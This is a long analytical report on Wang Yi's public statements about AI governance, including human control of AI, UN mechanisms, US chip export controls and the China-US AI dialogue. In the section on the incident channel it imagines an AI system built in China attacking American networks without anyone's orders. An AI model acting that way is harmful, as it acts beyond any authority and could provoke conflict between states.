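# Wang Yi's public remarks on AI governance

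## Who is Wang Yi, and whose position does he state when he speaks about AI?

Wang Yi (born 1953) is China's foreign minister and the Chinese Communist Party's senior foreign-policy official. Since 2024 he has spoken often about the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the rules, standards and institutions governments might use to steer the technology. He has discussed it at the United Nations (UN), at his yearly press conference in Beijing, at forums in China and in meetings with foreign visitors. He calls for AI that benefits all countries, a central role for the UN, and help for poorer countries that want to develop AI themselves.

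Wang speaks as an official of a one-party state in which Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary and China's president, has the last word on foreign policy. How much of what Wang says is his own view depends on what his posts allow him to decide, and is hard to judge without knowing how his remarks come to be published.

### Posts and authority

Wang is a career diplomat, not a technology official. He studied Japanese, served as ambassador in Tokyo from 2004 to 2007 and then ran the Taiwan Affairs Office, the government body for relations with Taiwan. He became foreign minister in March 2013 and served until December 2022, when Qin Gang succeeded him. China's leadership dismissed Qin after seven months, about a month after he was last seen in public, and Wang became foreign minister again on 25 July 2023. Wang had joined the Politburo, the Communist Party's body of roughly two dozen senior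 leaders, in 2022, and had directed the Office of the party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission since 1 January 2023.

As foreign minister, he directs the embassies, the negotiators at the UN and the spokespeople. He can decide where to press a proposal and how to word it. But the ministry belongs to the State Council, the cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, and it carries out foreign policy that the party sets.

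The party sets much of its foreign policy in the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, which Xi chairs. Wang's Office prepares the commission's business and checks that ministries follow its decisions. This role probably gives him more influence than the ministry does, because preparing the commission's papers lets him shape its choices, though outsiders cannot observe him doing so. Wang remained China's top diplomat while Qin was foreign minister, which suggests that the Office post ranks higher. Wang's Politburo seat also gives him a voice in the party's larger decisions, but he is not on the Standing Committee, the smaller group at the top.

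The Cyberspace Administration of China and other domestic agencies write the rules that Chinese AI companies must obey, and none of Wang's offices makes him a regulator of AI. In October 2026 Wang said that China and the United States should keep the development of AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). This was a diplomatic position, and other officials would have to turn it into a rule before it bound anyone.

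### Transcripts, readouts and news reports

Wang's remarks reach the public in several forms, some of which are better evidence than others. The ministry publishes some of his speeches in full. A full text is the best guide to his wording and the only safe basis for concluding that he left a subject out, though speakers can depart from a prepared text. More often, the ministry publishes a readout, a summary of a speech or meeting that its staff select and edit. Xinhua, the state news agency, writes its own reports. These are also official, but the agency's editors choose what to lead with and what to omit.

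The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summaries of Xi's speeches can leave out substantive points. At the summit of the G20, the group of large economies, in Rio de Janeiro on 18 November 2024, Xi's speech *Working Together for a Fair and Equitable Global Governance System* (2024) called for AI that benefits everyone and is "not a game of the rich countries and the wealthy". The ministry's readout of the session, *President Xi Jinping Continues to Attend the 19th G20 Summit* (2024), kept the call for AI that benefits everyone but omitted the phrase about rich countries and the wealthy. It also omitted Xi's mention of a UN resolution on AI capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries gain the skills, computing infrastructure and data they need.

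Xinhua's *At G20 summit, Xi urges a fair, equitable global governance system* (2024) also omits the phrase "game of rich countries". BusinessWorld's *China's Xi says AI should not be a 'game of rich countries'* credits the phrase to Xinhua, so the agency must have published it in another dispatch. A reader with only the ministry's readout would have thought that Xi never said it. A readout is good evidence that a government wants a position on the record, but an omission is poor evidence that the speaker didn't say something.

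Wang's own speeches go through the same process. On 25 September 2024, he addressed a UN meeting on AI capacity-building that China and Zambia hosted. The next day, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a readout, *Wang Yi Attends the High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building* (2024), which opened with the meeting's purpose of carrying out the UN resolution and helping developing countries benefit equally from AI. Xinhua's report had a sharper title, *AI should not be used to maintain hegemony* (2024). The full text, Wang's *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (2024), followed on 30 September, with a title closer to the readout. Anyone who read only Xinhua's coverage would have taken the speech as an attack on American power first and an offer to poorer countries second.

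Translation can also leave out part of what Wang said. In Xinhua's English report of the October 2026 remarks, he says that China and the United States have the capability and the responsibility to develop and govern AI together. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *王毅:中美有能力及責任共同發展和管控AI* (2026), quoting the ministry's Chinese website, reports that he also called the two "first-tier" AI countries. The phrase, which Xinhua's English report omits, is telling because Wang usually presents China as one developing country among many.

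Chinese state media use "FM" for both the foreign minister and the foreign ministry, so a reader who searches headlines will attribute many statements to Wang that he never made. The "Chinese FM" in Xinhua's headline about hegemony was Wang, but in Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026) it was Mao Ning, a ministry spokesperson.

### Questions at the March press conference

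Each March the foreign minister holds a press conference during the session of the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature. In 2026 Wang took 21 questions from Chinese and foreign media in 90 minutes, according to The Star's *Five key insights from the Foreign Minister’s press conference* (2026). If reporters could ask whatever they liked, his answers on AI would show how he handles a subject he had not chosen.

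They probably cannot. There appears to be no reliable public account of how the ministry picks the questions, but Chatham House's *The Chinese foreign minister's press conference showed Beijing is still reticent* (2025) describes that year's session as pre-scripted, and Shi (2025), in *China's 'heart will always be with the Global South'*, calls it "carefully choreographed". The wording of some questions also suggests planning. In the 2024 transcript printed by Zhengzhou Daily (2024), a Xinhua reporter says that many world leaders find the international order out of date, names two official Chinese slogans about a multipolar world and inclusive globalisation, and invites Wang to expand on them.

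Photographs from the same day in Caixin Global (2024), however, show journalists with their hands up, though they could still have been called on from a list of names on the podium. A cautious reading is that a question on AI at this event shows the ministry was content to have the subject raised. It does not show that a reporter forced the subject on Wang, and a year without such a question would not show that he dodged one.

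### The two initiatives

When Wang speaks about AI, he usually cites a text that bears Xi's name. At the 2024 press conference, he spoke of "the Global AI Governance Initiative put forward by President Xi", in the words of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's readout, *Wang Yi on Global AI Governance* (2024).

The Initiative, issued in October 2023, is a non-binding list of principles and the basic statement of China's position. It gives development and security equal weight and calls for governance frameworks and standards based on broad consensus (the Chinese text is available from the Shanghai Development and Reform Commission as *全球人工智能治理倡议*, 2023). It says AI should be "people-centred" and serve the common good of humanity. Countries that supply AI products or services abroad should respect the recipient countries' sovereignty and laws, and nobody should use a lead in AI to manipulate opinion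 or interfere in another country's politics. The Initiative also calls on states to work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists and organised crime, and on major powers in particular to be careful with its military uses. It says every country has an equal right to develop AI, opposes exclusive blocs and technological monopolies, and supports talks at the UN on an international institution for AI.

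Xi's Global Governance Initiative of September 2025 is much broader. It proposes reforming international institutions in general, with the UN at the centre and a larger voice for developing countries, and AI is one of several fields it covers. Wang told a UN meeting in May 2026 that nearly 160 countries and international organisations had responded positively to the initiative, according to Zhang (2026) in *China proposes reforms on AI, UN and global governance at UN meeting*.

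### How the "game" line travelled

Xi's sentence from Rio shows how quickly a phrase can pass from a leader's speech into state media. Three days after the speech, the Global Times editorial *AI development cannot be a game of rich countries* (2024) used it to frame a discussion of a new AI committee at an internet conference in China.

In January 2025, after the United States announced new controls on AI exports, the ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun used the phrase in reply, according to Global Times' *AI is humanity's common asset* (2025). The newspaper's headline credits the "Chinese FM", so the remark is easy to attribute to Wang by mistake. Xi had offered the phrase to the G20 as a general principle, but Guo used it to complain about one government.

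Premier Li Qiang used a variation of the phrase in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* (Sobhan, 2025) reports that he warned AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He referred to the few rather than the rich, which suited a speech that criticised monopolies and restrictions on chips.

China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, used a version of the phrase there on 5 May 2026. *China calls for stronger cooperation over AI* (Zhang, 2026) translates him as saying that AI must not become "the preserve of rich countries or wealthy elites". The headline of Global Times' report on China's message at the same meeting, *China calls for preventing AI from becoming ‘a game’* (2026), went back to the wording of a "game" for a few wealthy countries. The phrase may therefore seem to have spread partly because translators and headline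 writers knew the original. A month later Mao Ning used another version, in which AI was not the exclusive domain of "major countries".

Wang does not appear to have used the phrase in English or Chinese, though he had good opportunities to. On 23 November 2024, five days after the Rio summit, he briefed the travelling press on Xi's trip, and Wen Hui Bao (2024) printed his account at length. He listed the five fields in which Xi had made proposals to the G20, including the digital field, and told the reporters that delegations in the room had asked for the full text. He did not mention AI. Xinhua's shorter English version, *Wang: Xi's LatAm trip promotes friendship, cooperation, development* (2024), does not mention it either.

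A full text exists of Wang's speech to the G20 foreign ministers in Johannesburg on 21 February 2025, *Be the Driving Force for the Progress of History* (Wang, 2025). In it he cited Xi's Rio speech by name and urged countries to "view each other as partners rather than rivals", which is Xi's exact wording from Rio. Two sentences later he turned to AI but did not repeat Xi's "game" line, although he, or whoever drafted the speech, had Xi's text to hand.

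His nearest wording came on 27 October 2025 at the Lanting Forum, the ministry's series of policy talks, where he said AI should not be "monopolized by a few countries". That is closer to Li's version than to Xi's. The quotation comes from a readout, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi: All Countries Should Stand Together to Tackle Pressing Challenges* (2025), and the ministry drew at least one other readout from the same speech, *Wang Yi: All Countries Should Actively Respond to the Aspirations of the Global South* (2025). Wang probably didn't use the word "game", but the ministry's editors could have removed it, as they once did from a summary of Xi's speech.

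### How far the remarks are his own

Wang Yi's remarks on AI mostly repeat positions that are not his own. In the October 2025 readout, he calls on countries to form "a governance framework and standards with broad consensus", which is an English translation of a phrase in the 2023 Initiative. His warning against malicious abuse of AI also has a counterpart there. Wang regularly briefs reporters on what Xi said abroad as part of his job, and he did so again after Xi's 2025 trip to South Korea, according to Xinhua's *Xi's attendance at 32nd APEC Economic Leaders' Meeting guides Asia-Pacific cooperation* (2025).

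Ideas can also move up from Wang's ministry to Xi. Wang gave his UN speech on the AI divide, the gap between countries that can develop and use AI and those that cannot, nearly two months before Xi spoke in Rio. Diplomats who answer to Wang's ministry produced the UN resolution that Xi cited there. The ministry was therefore already working on the idea that AI should not belong to the rich when Xi put it in memorable words. It is unknown who drafted Xi's sentence, but officials under Wang may well have helped write it.

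Wang most clearly controls which approved positions he presents to each audience, and in what tone. Some of the imagery may also be his. At the 2024 press conference he said that with AI "brakes should be checked before setting off", and nothing in the Initiative resembles that. New commitments, however, are probably not his to make. He called China and the United States "first-tier" AI countries in October 2026, after Xi had visited the United States, and it is safer to read the phrase as approved policy than as an improvised remark.

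## What rules and institutions does he want for AI?

Wang gave his two fullest accounts of AI governance in 2024, to reporters in Beijing in March and to diplomats at the UN in September. He discussed it more briefly in a speech in Beijing in October 2025. Full texts of all three exist.

Wang wants people to keep control of AI and every country to have a say in the rules through the UN. He is much clearer about who should make the rules than about what they should forbid.

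### Three principles, March 2024

At the NPC press conference on 7 March 2024, a Phoenix TV reporter asked for China's position on AI cooperation between major countries. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's full transcript, *Foreign Minister Wang Yi Meets the Press* (2024), Wang addressed this in half a sentence, saying that such cooperation is "vital", as is capacity-building for developing countries. He spent most of his answer on how the world as a whole should govern AI.

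He began by giving development and security equal emphasis. That rules out both stopping AI and ignoring its dangers, but it doesn't help a government decide what to do when a safeguard would slow the technology down. His remark about brakes favours caution, especially in Chinese. In the ministry's English version, brakes "should be checked before setting off". In the Chinese text that Zhengzhou Daily printed, Wang talks of fitting the brakes (装好刹车) before taking to the road. This suggests that the car has no working brakes yet, though it would be unwise to conclude much from one verb.

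Wang then said governments must ensure that AI is a force for good, is safe, and is fair.

Wang says that to be a force for good, AI should serve the welfare of all humanity and conform to ethics, international law and "the trend of human civilization". No one could test a product against the last of these. International law comes closest to a standard that an outsider could apply, though states disagree about how existing law covers AI.

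The safety principle has the most technical content. Wang said that AI should "always be placed under human control", which ordinarily means that people can direct, correct and stop a system. He did not say how much control is enough. His wording would fit either a rule that a person must approve every action or a rule that somebody must be able to switch the system off.

He also asked for constant improvement in interpretability (how well people can tell why a system acts as it does) and predictability (how well they can foresee what it will do). Both affect how well people can control a system. Developers train modern AI systems on large amounts of data instead of writing the rules by hand, so they often cannot explain a particular output. A supervisor who doesn't understand why a system is doing something will have trouble knowing when to step in. Finally, Wang wanted plans to assess and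 control risks, which requires working out in advance how a system might do harm and how likely that is, then deciding what to do about it.

AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, described the formula of three things to "ensure" as new at the time and read the inclusion of safety as a strong signal of government attention. Much of the substance was not new. In the 2023 Initiative, which the Shanghai Development and Reform Commission reproduces in Chinese, Xi had already called for AI to become steadily safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer. It is also unsurprising for a minister listing principles for AI to include safety. Better evidence of government attention is that Wang himself raised interpretability and predictability when asked about relations between major powers.

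Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". The ministry's translators wrote "security" where Wang balanced it against development, and "safety" where he named his principle. Chinese listeners heard the same word both times, and could take it to cover accidents, attacks and threats to the state. English readers who work on AI safety may therefore read more of their own concern into the principle than Wang intended.

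Under the principle of fairness, Wang said that countries should set up an international AI governance institution within the UN framework, and that all countries should take part in AI development and benefit from it on equal terms. Separately from the three principles, he criticized the "small yard, high fence", the US policy of tightly restricting a few technologies such as advanced chips.

Very little of what Wang proposes is specific enough to check. Observers can check whether a UN institution for AI exists, and whether China kept Wang's promise to submit a draft resolution on AI capacity-building to the UN General Assembly, which it did within months. They could also find out whether a country has a plan for assessing AI risks, but Wang set no standard for judging the plan. His call for "constantly improving" interpretability is weaker still, since any progress would meet it.

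### The September 2024 speech

Representatives of more than 80 countries and international organisations attended the UN meeting on capacity-building on 25 September, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. A resolution had already been adopted when Wang spoke there.

He began by saying that China develops AI for people's well-being, keeps it under human control with technologies that people can monitor and trace, and tries to limit its use of energy and resources. He then gave three principles for governing AI internationally. These describe how governments should make rules, while the March principles mostly describe what AI should be like.

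Wang wants governments to take a comprehensive and balanced approach that deals with ethics, safety, standards, capacity-building and institutions together. He called a "biased or selective approach" neither advisable nor feasible. He did not say whom he meant, but he was probably thinking of efforts that concentrate on the dangers of AI and leave out poorer countries' access to it. He also wants governments to be fair to all. He considers AI a common asset of humanity and says nobody should build walls around it or use it to maintain hegemony. His last principle is multilateralism, with an AI governance mechanism inside the UN framework in which every country takes part.

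In his remarks on multilateralism, Wang added that judgments "based solely on one's own values would only create division and obstacles". The ministry's readout omits this sentence but keeps the line about hegemony. Geopolitechs' *Chinese Foreign Minister at UN*, a newsletter article with its own translation of the speech, put the objection in its headline.

There is a fair argument behind it. If a few governments write AI rules around their own political values, other countries will be bound by rules they had no part in writing, and may refuse to follow them. Wang said "solely", so he was not asking anyone to leave values out. China was also willing to agree on common language with the United States. As Geopolitechs points out, China had supported a US-led UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that March, and Washington supported China's in July.

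Every standard for AI rests on somebody's values. Banning the use of AI to track political dissidents would rest on a view about free speech, and so would allowing it. Wang gave no way to tell a shared value from one that a few countries are imposing, so a government could use his sentence against almost any rule it disliked. The speech also shows his own values. When he spoke of "equal rights", he meant the rights of countries. He did not mention the rights of individuals against a government or company that uses AI on them.

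The practical part was the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. Wang summarised it under five headings:

- **Infrastructure.** China would work with other countries, mainly developing ones, to build AI and digital infrastructure that works across borders.
- **Industry.** China would cooperate on developing models and putting them to use, set up an international platform for capacity-building, and help build open-source communities, in which developers publish their work for others to use and change.
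- **Skills.** China would run short and medium-term training programmes, and hold ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025, primarily for developing countries.
- **Data.** China would help countries develop language resources for AI, so that systems serve more languages and cultures.
- **Safety.** China would share its policies and technical practices in testing, evaluating, certifying and regulating AI.

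The written plan, which Geopolitechs reprints, goes further than the speech in places. It includes joint laboratories, a possible global platform for sharing data, and work against racial and other bias in data sets and algorithms. It also addresses personal privacy and the digital rights of women and children.

The plan commits China to less than its length suggests. Nine of the ten actions use the phrase "is ready to". Only the action on workshops, which promises ten of them, contains a number and a deadline. These were to build on a workshop China had already held with the UN Secretariat in Shanghai, which drew participants from nearly 40 countries. An outsider could check whether China held the ten workshops, but its pledge to be "ready to work with other countries" on data infrastructure has no clear point of completion. Workshops are also a modest form of help. They can teach officials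 what a model does and how other governments regulate it, but they don't give a country computing power.

Wang also proposed a "group of friends" for AI capacity-building. At the UN, a group of friends is an informal coalition of member states that work together on a cause they support. It can draft resolutions and keep a subject on the agenda, but it cannot make rules.

### Institution, mechanism, main channel

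Between March 2024 and October 2025, Wang described the UN's role in AI in three ways, each weaker-sounding than the last. He first asked for an "institution" under the UN framework, then for a "mechanism" within it. At the Lanting Forum on 27 October 2025, he supported the UN "as the main channel in global AI governance" (Wang, *Implementing the Global Governance Initiative for a Community with a Shared Future*, 2025). A reader could take this as a retreat from asking for a new body.

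In March 2024 Wang used the Chinese word *jigou* (机构), an organisation or body. For September, the ministry's translators and Geopolitechs both chose "mechanism", so he almost certainly switched to *jizhi* (机制), a much looser word that can mean an organisation or just a yearly meeting. At the March press conference he had used *jizhi* for China's regular talks on AI with individual governments, and the ministry's English transcript calls BRICS, a group of states that holds summits, "the BRICS mechanism".

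In October 2025, Wang used the phrase *zhuqudao* (主渠道), literally "main channel", according to the bilingual text from the translation site Yizhiyoudao (2025). The same text shows that in the prepared speech he said AI should not become the "patent" (专利) of a few countries, rather than using Xi's word "game". In Chinese, "patent" is commonly used for something that a few people keep to themselves.

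So the wording did loosen. It is harder to show that the policy did, for several reasons.

Wang's wording in March 2024 was unusually strong. He said that countries should set up a UN institution for AI, whereas the Initiative supports only talks about one. He may have said this only to keep a spoken answer short, in which case he moved back towards Xi's more careful position when he used the word "mechanism".

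The term "main channel" also predates the apparent retreat. *以联合国为“主渠道”的全球人工智能治理进程* (Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji, 2026) traces it to a declaration from the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, two months before Wang asked for a mechanism. China was using both terms at once, and they don't conflict, because "main channel" describes the UN's standing among the many places where governments discuss AI, while a "mechanism" is something the UN might set up.

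In August 2025, according to the two scholars, the UN General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy. These are arguably the mechanism Wang had asked for, so by October he had less reason to keep asking.

The less innocent reading is still partly plausible. A panel that writes assessments and a forum that holds discussions are far from being a governing institution. The United States had already told the Security Council that it rejected centralised international control of AI, so China had little hope of getting more. The phrase "main channel" lets China support the UN without asking it for more than it can deliver. Wang probably adjusted his request to what the UN could agree on, and the texts do not show that China ever wanted a strong regulator and then gave up on it.

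China's term "main channel" is vague. Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji of Fudan University in Shanghai say it does not give the UN exclusive authority. In their reading, the UN connects the various institutions, aligns their rules and supplies public goods, while other bodies continue their own work. This is a scholarly interpretation, not the ministry's definition, but it fits Wang's October sentence, in which the UN guides countries to align their strategies, rules and technical standards. The countries would still make the rules. A Chinese envoy in Vienna was still using the term "main channel" in April 2026, according to Xinhua's *Envoy* (2026).

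The vagueness is useful to China, because calling the UN the main channel leaves room for other bodies. In the same speech, Wang endorsed the UN's role and then immediately promoted WAICO, a new AI organisation that China had initiated. In March 2024, though, he had told reporters that the world has only one system, with the UN at its core, and that no country should set up its own. In October 2025 he said that China wanted to "reform and improve, rather than replace" the existing system. He would presumably defend WAICO as he defended two development banks that China helped to found, which he called "useful complements" to existing financial institutions elsewhere in the speech in which he promoted WAICO. Whether WAICO complements the UN or competes with it will depend on what it does.

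### The General Assembly's general debate

Leaders or ministers speak for their countries at the UN General Assembly's general debate each September. Wang has spoken at only one of the four debates since he became foreign minister again in July 2023, the one in 2024, so they are a limited source for his views on the UN and AI. Vice President Han Zheng spoke for China in 2023, Premier Li Qiang spoke in 2025 (Li's *Full text*, 2025), and Han spoke again in 2026 (Han's *Full text*, 2026, published by Xinhua). ABC News' *China, as usual, uses UN speech to promote global development* (2026) called Han's statements on AI that year mild.

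Wang gave the 2024 speech, a survey of Chinese foreign policy in which AI had a small place. The UN's 20-minute recording, United Nations' *China* (2024), lists him first as Xi's special representative and then as foreign minister. He appears in the speech to have endorsed the UN as the main channel for AI governance, three days after calling for a mechanism. If so, he used both terms in the same week, which makes it even less likely that he retreated from one to the other.

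### What he leaves undefined

In his three texts, Wang does not explain what should happen to a country or company that breaks the rules. He proposed no penalties, inspections or complaints procedure. The UN's existing tools would not provide enforcement either. Most of those that apply directly to AI are guidelines and voluntary commitments, as Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji acknowledge, and it is often unclear whether anyone follows them.

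Wang's fullest statements on keeping AI under human control do not mention military AI, where losing control might do the most harm. In 2024 and 2025 he repeated many of the Initiative's points, but not its call for major powers to be careful with military uses, even when a reporter asked him about major powers. The omission from the September speech is understandable, because the meeting was about helping poorer countries. The UN's new scientific panel and dialogue also cover only non-military AI.

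He set no limits on frontier models, the most capable systems at any given time. He specified no ability that a model must not have, no amount of computing power above which extra rules would apply, and no test that a developer must pass before release. A government could agree with everything he said in March 2024 and still let its companies build whatever they liked, as long as it had some plan for the risks.

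The action plan comes closest to a concrete proposal when it discusses verification. Its goals include "global, interoperable AI risk assessment frameworks" under the UN and joint risk assessment of AI research and applications. If governments took the second goal literally, foreign experts might examine Chinese models and Chinese experts might examine American ones. But the plan does not specify who would assess whom, or what access the assessors would have. In the matching action, China offers only to share its policies and technical practices, which is much less than letting other governments test its models.

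At the general debate in September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Lin (2026), in *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*. China's plan has something like the framework but not the independent oversight. Independent overseers would need access to Chinese laboratories, which would be hard to reconcile with the weight China gives to sovereignty. They would also need access to American laboratories, and Wang has not asked for that either.

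## How does he speak about the United States and AI?

Wang attacks American restrictions on technology and also calls on China and the United States to manage AI together. The attacks were more prominent in 2024 and 2025. In 2026, as Xi and President Donald Trump met more often, Wang talked mostly about cooperation, although Washington kept the restrictions in force and added to them.

### "Small yard, high fence"

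The metaphor comes from the United States, where Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Joe Biden, used it for controls on technologies with military value. The most important controls for AI are on chips. Developers train large models on thousands of specialised processors, most of which the US company Nvidia designs. A country that cannot get enough of them has to train fewer or smaller models, or wait longer for results. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.

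In March 2024 Wang said that trying to fence other countries off from AI would "result in mistakes with historic consequences", according to Caixin's *Foreign Minister Says Beijing Ready to Work With Other Countries on AI* (2024). He said it would not stop other countries' technology from advancing, but would break up international supply chains and weaken humanity's ability to deal with risks together.

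Few people would dispute the point about supply chains, since export controls are meant to cut some of them, and the US government considers the disruption justified. The point about risk deserves more attention. If Chinese and American developers see each other as threats, they will probably share less about how their systems fail, and each will be tempted to skip precautions that might let the other catch up. But governments can negotiate over a dangerous technology without first lifting their embargoes, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they signed arms control treaties while Western limits on exports to the Soviet bloc stayed in force.

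Washington first argued that advanced chips would help China's armed forces design weapons and make faster decisions, and would help its police with surveillance. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent offered a newer argument, saying that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Wang's three reasons address neither argument, since someone could accept everything he said about supply chains and still oppose selling processors to a rival's military.

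### The DeepSeek question, March 2025

At the following year's press conference, Wang got a friendlier question from a reporter for CGTN, the international arm of Chinese state television. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released a model in January 2025 that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. According to the transcript from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the reporter called DeepSeek's emergence impressive, cited a view that the United States cannot accept China getting ahead, and asked Wang about competition in science and technology.

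Wang replied that "where there is blockade, there is breakthrough". He placed DeepSeek in a line of Chinese achievements from the atomic bomb through satellites, space missions, 5G and quantum computing. He compared Chinese technology to Nezha, the mythological boy hero of that winter's biggest Chinese film. He said that "small yard, high fence" could not suppress the spirit of innovation, and ended by offering to share the results of Chinese research with other countries, especially poorer ones.

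This works better as a speech than as an argument. A list of successes cannot show that foreign pressure caused them, and Wang left out any field where China is still behind. He mentioned chipmaking only as something outsiders had tried to suppress, not as a breakthrough. The atomic bomb is an awkward example, because Washington's complaint is that China puts advanced technology to military use. China would also have little reason to object to blockades if they reliably led to breakthroughs.

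DeepSeek is also a more complicated case than the answer implies. The company reported using about 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips to train the model underlying its January release. Nvidia had designed the H800 to stay just within the first version of the American export limits, and Washington closed that gap in October 2023. DeepSeek's engineers did a great deal with limited hardware, but that hardware was designed in America and had been allowed by a gap in the limits.

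### Have the controls failed?

If the chip restrictions were meant to stop Chinese AI, they have failed and Wang was right, since Bessent could hardly warn of dangerous Chinese models otherwise. But Bessent spoke of keeping a lead, which only requires China to advance more slowly than it otherwise would have. Wang has not addressed that aim, and it is harder to test, because nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be if their developers had been free to buy any chip.

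The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Bessent said that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was the H200, from Nvidia's second tier, and that Chinese customers had ordered few of them. He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, though he thought it was "probably many years behind" in that effort. He is an interested party, and there are other possible explanations for the low orders. Chinese chips may already be good enough for many purposes, which would support Wang, or Beijing may want its companies to buy Chinese chips even where these are worse.

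Another detail in the same report counts against Wang. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again, extending them to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. If Chinese companies could get all the computing power they needed at home, they would have little reason to rent it abroad, and there would be little for Washington to restrict. The new rule therefore suggests that Chinese companies were getting round the old controls and that American chips were still worth the trouble.

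The controls have probably slowed China without stopping it. They have also given it a strong reason to build a separate supply chain, as Wang predicted. His prediction about risk has been less accurate so far, because the two governments agreed to talk about the dangers of AI while the controls were still in place. The governments might have agreed on more without the controls.

Wang also said at the March 2025 press conference, in reply to a Reuters question about tariffs, that no country should "fantasize" that it could suppress China and keep good relations with it. By the autumn of 2026, the United States was close to doing both.

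### From Beijing to Washington: the AI dialogue

The two governments had discussed AI under Biden. Wang met Secretary of State Antony Blinken in Beijing in April 2024, and they agreed to hold a first official meeting on the subject, which took place in Geneva that May. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. During the visit or just after it, Bessent said that the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep non-state actors from getting AI models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Wang briefed the press on the summit on 15 May. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' text, *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), has seven questions and answers covering Taiwan, trade, Iran, Ukraine and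 student exchanges. It does not mention AI, even where Wang lists the fields in which the presidents wanted more contact.

Four days later a ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, announced that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue between the two governments on AI, and called China and the United States "two leading AI powers", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Perhaps officials had not settled the details by the 15th. It may also have mattered that Wang was not going to manage the subject. The dialogue first met in September, during a round of trade talks in the United States, and the commerce ministry announced it, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The treasury secretary is the American official who talks about it most. Wang speaks for a policy of cooperation on AI, but economic officials seem to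 do much of the negotiating.

Xi then paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. The two governments announced that their dialogue would cover the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and that they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions of the announcement. They match closely, but the American version uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese version uses "AI". China did not adopt the American wording, but Qianlong's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026) reports that a Chinese spokesperson said China respected it.

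According to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), Bessent later said the channel would let each government warn the other in time if something went seriously wrong with AI in its country. The other government would then be less likely to misread what was happening. For example, if an AI system built in China began attacking American computer networks without anyone's orders, Washington might think the attack was deliberate. An early call from Beijing could prevent retaliation, if Washington believed it. That would be useful even if the two governments agreed on nothing else about AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

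Briefing reporters on 26 September, Wang said that the healthy, safe and orderly development of AI depended on cooperation between China and the United States. In the full text, published in Xinhua's *开辟大国相处正确之道 书写中美关系历史新篇* (2026), he attributes the main points to Xi, namely that both countries are major AI powers, that they have the capability and the responsibility to develop and control AI well, and that they should use their respective strengths instead of guarding against each other. Only the next sentence, on using the dialogue and preventing misuse, describes an agreement between the two presidents.

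The English version makes this less clear. Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) says that Xi and Trump together pointed out that the countries should not guard against each other. The difference matters because the chip controls are meant to guard against China. The new controls in November suggest that Trump had not rejected that aim, though a reader of the English might conclude that he had.

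### Xiong'an, October 2026

On 23 October Wang met two Americans, John Thornton and Thomas Friedman, at a forum on global governance in Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing. Thornton is co-chair of the Asia Society's board of trustees. Friedman is a columnist for The New York Times who had already argued in print for cooperation between the United States and China on AI. Neither could commit the United States to anything, but both were sympathetic listeners with an audience there.

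Wang told them that the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to govern AI well, repeating Xi's wording from September in his own voice. He then went further than he had in his September briefing, saying, according to Xinhua, that the two should not only guard against risks but also "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards".

Discussing globally applicable rules is more ambitious than a dialogue about risks or a channel for incidents. Such rules would bind, or at least put pressure on, every other country, while an incident channel changes how two governments treat each other. The proposal also differs greatly from Wang's "small yard, high fence" speech of 2024, in which he presented the United States as the country trying to shut others out of AI. He was now proposing it as China's partner in discussing the rules.

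### Shenzhen, November 2026

Wang spoke by phone with Secretary of State Marco Rubio on 11 November, a week before the Shenzhen leaders' meeting of APEC, the forum of 21 Pacific economies. China called the conversation "positive and constructive". The Straits Times' *China's foreign minister says call with US' Rubio was 'positive and constructive'* (2026) reports that the two sides were planning new AI talks but disputes over technology limits remained.

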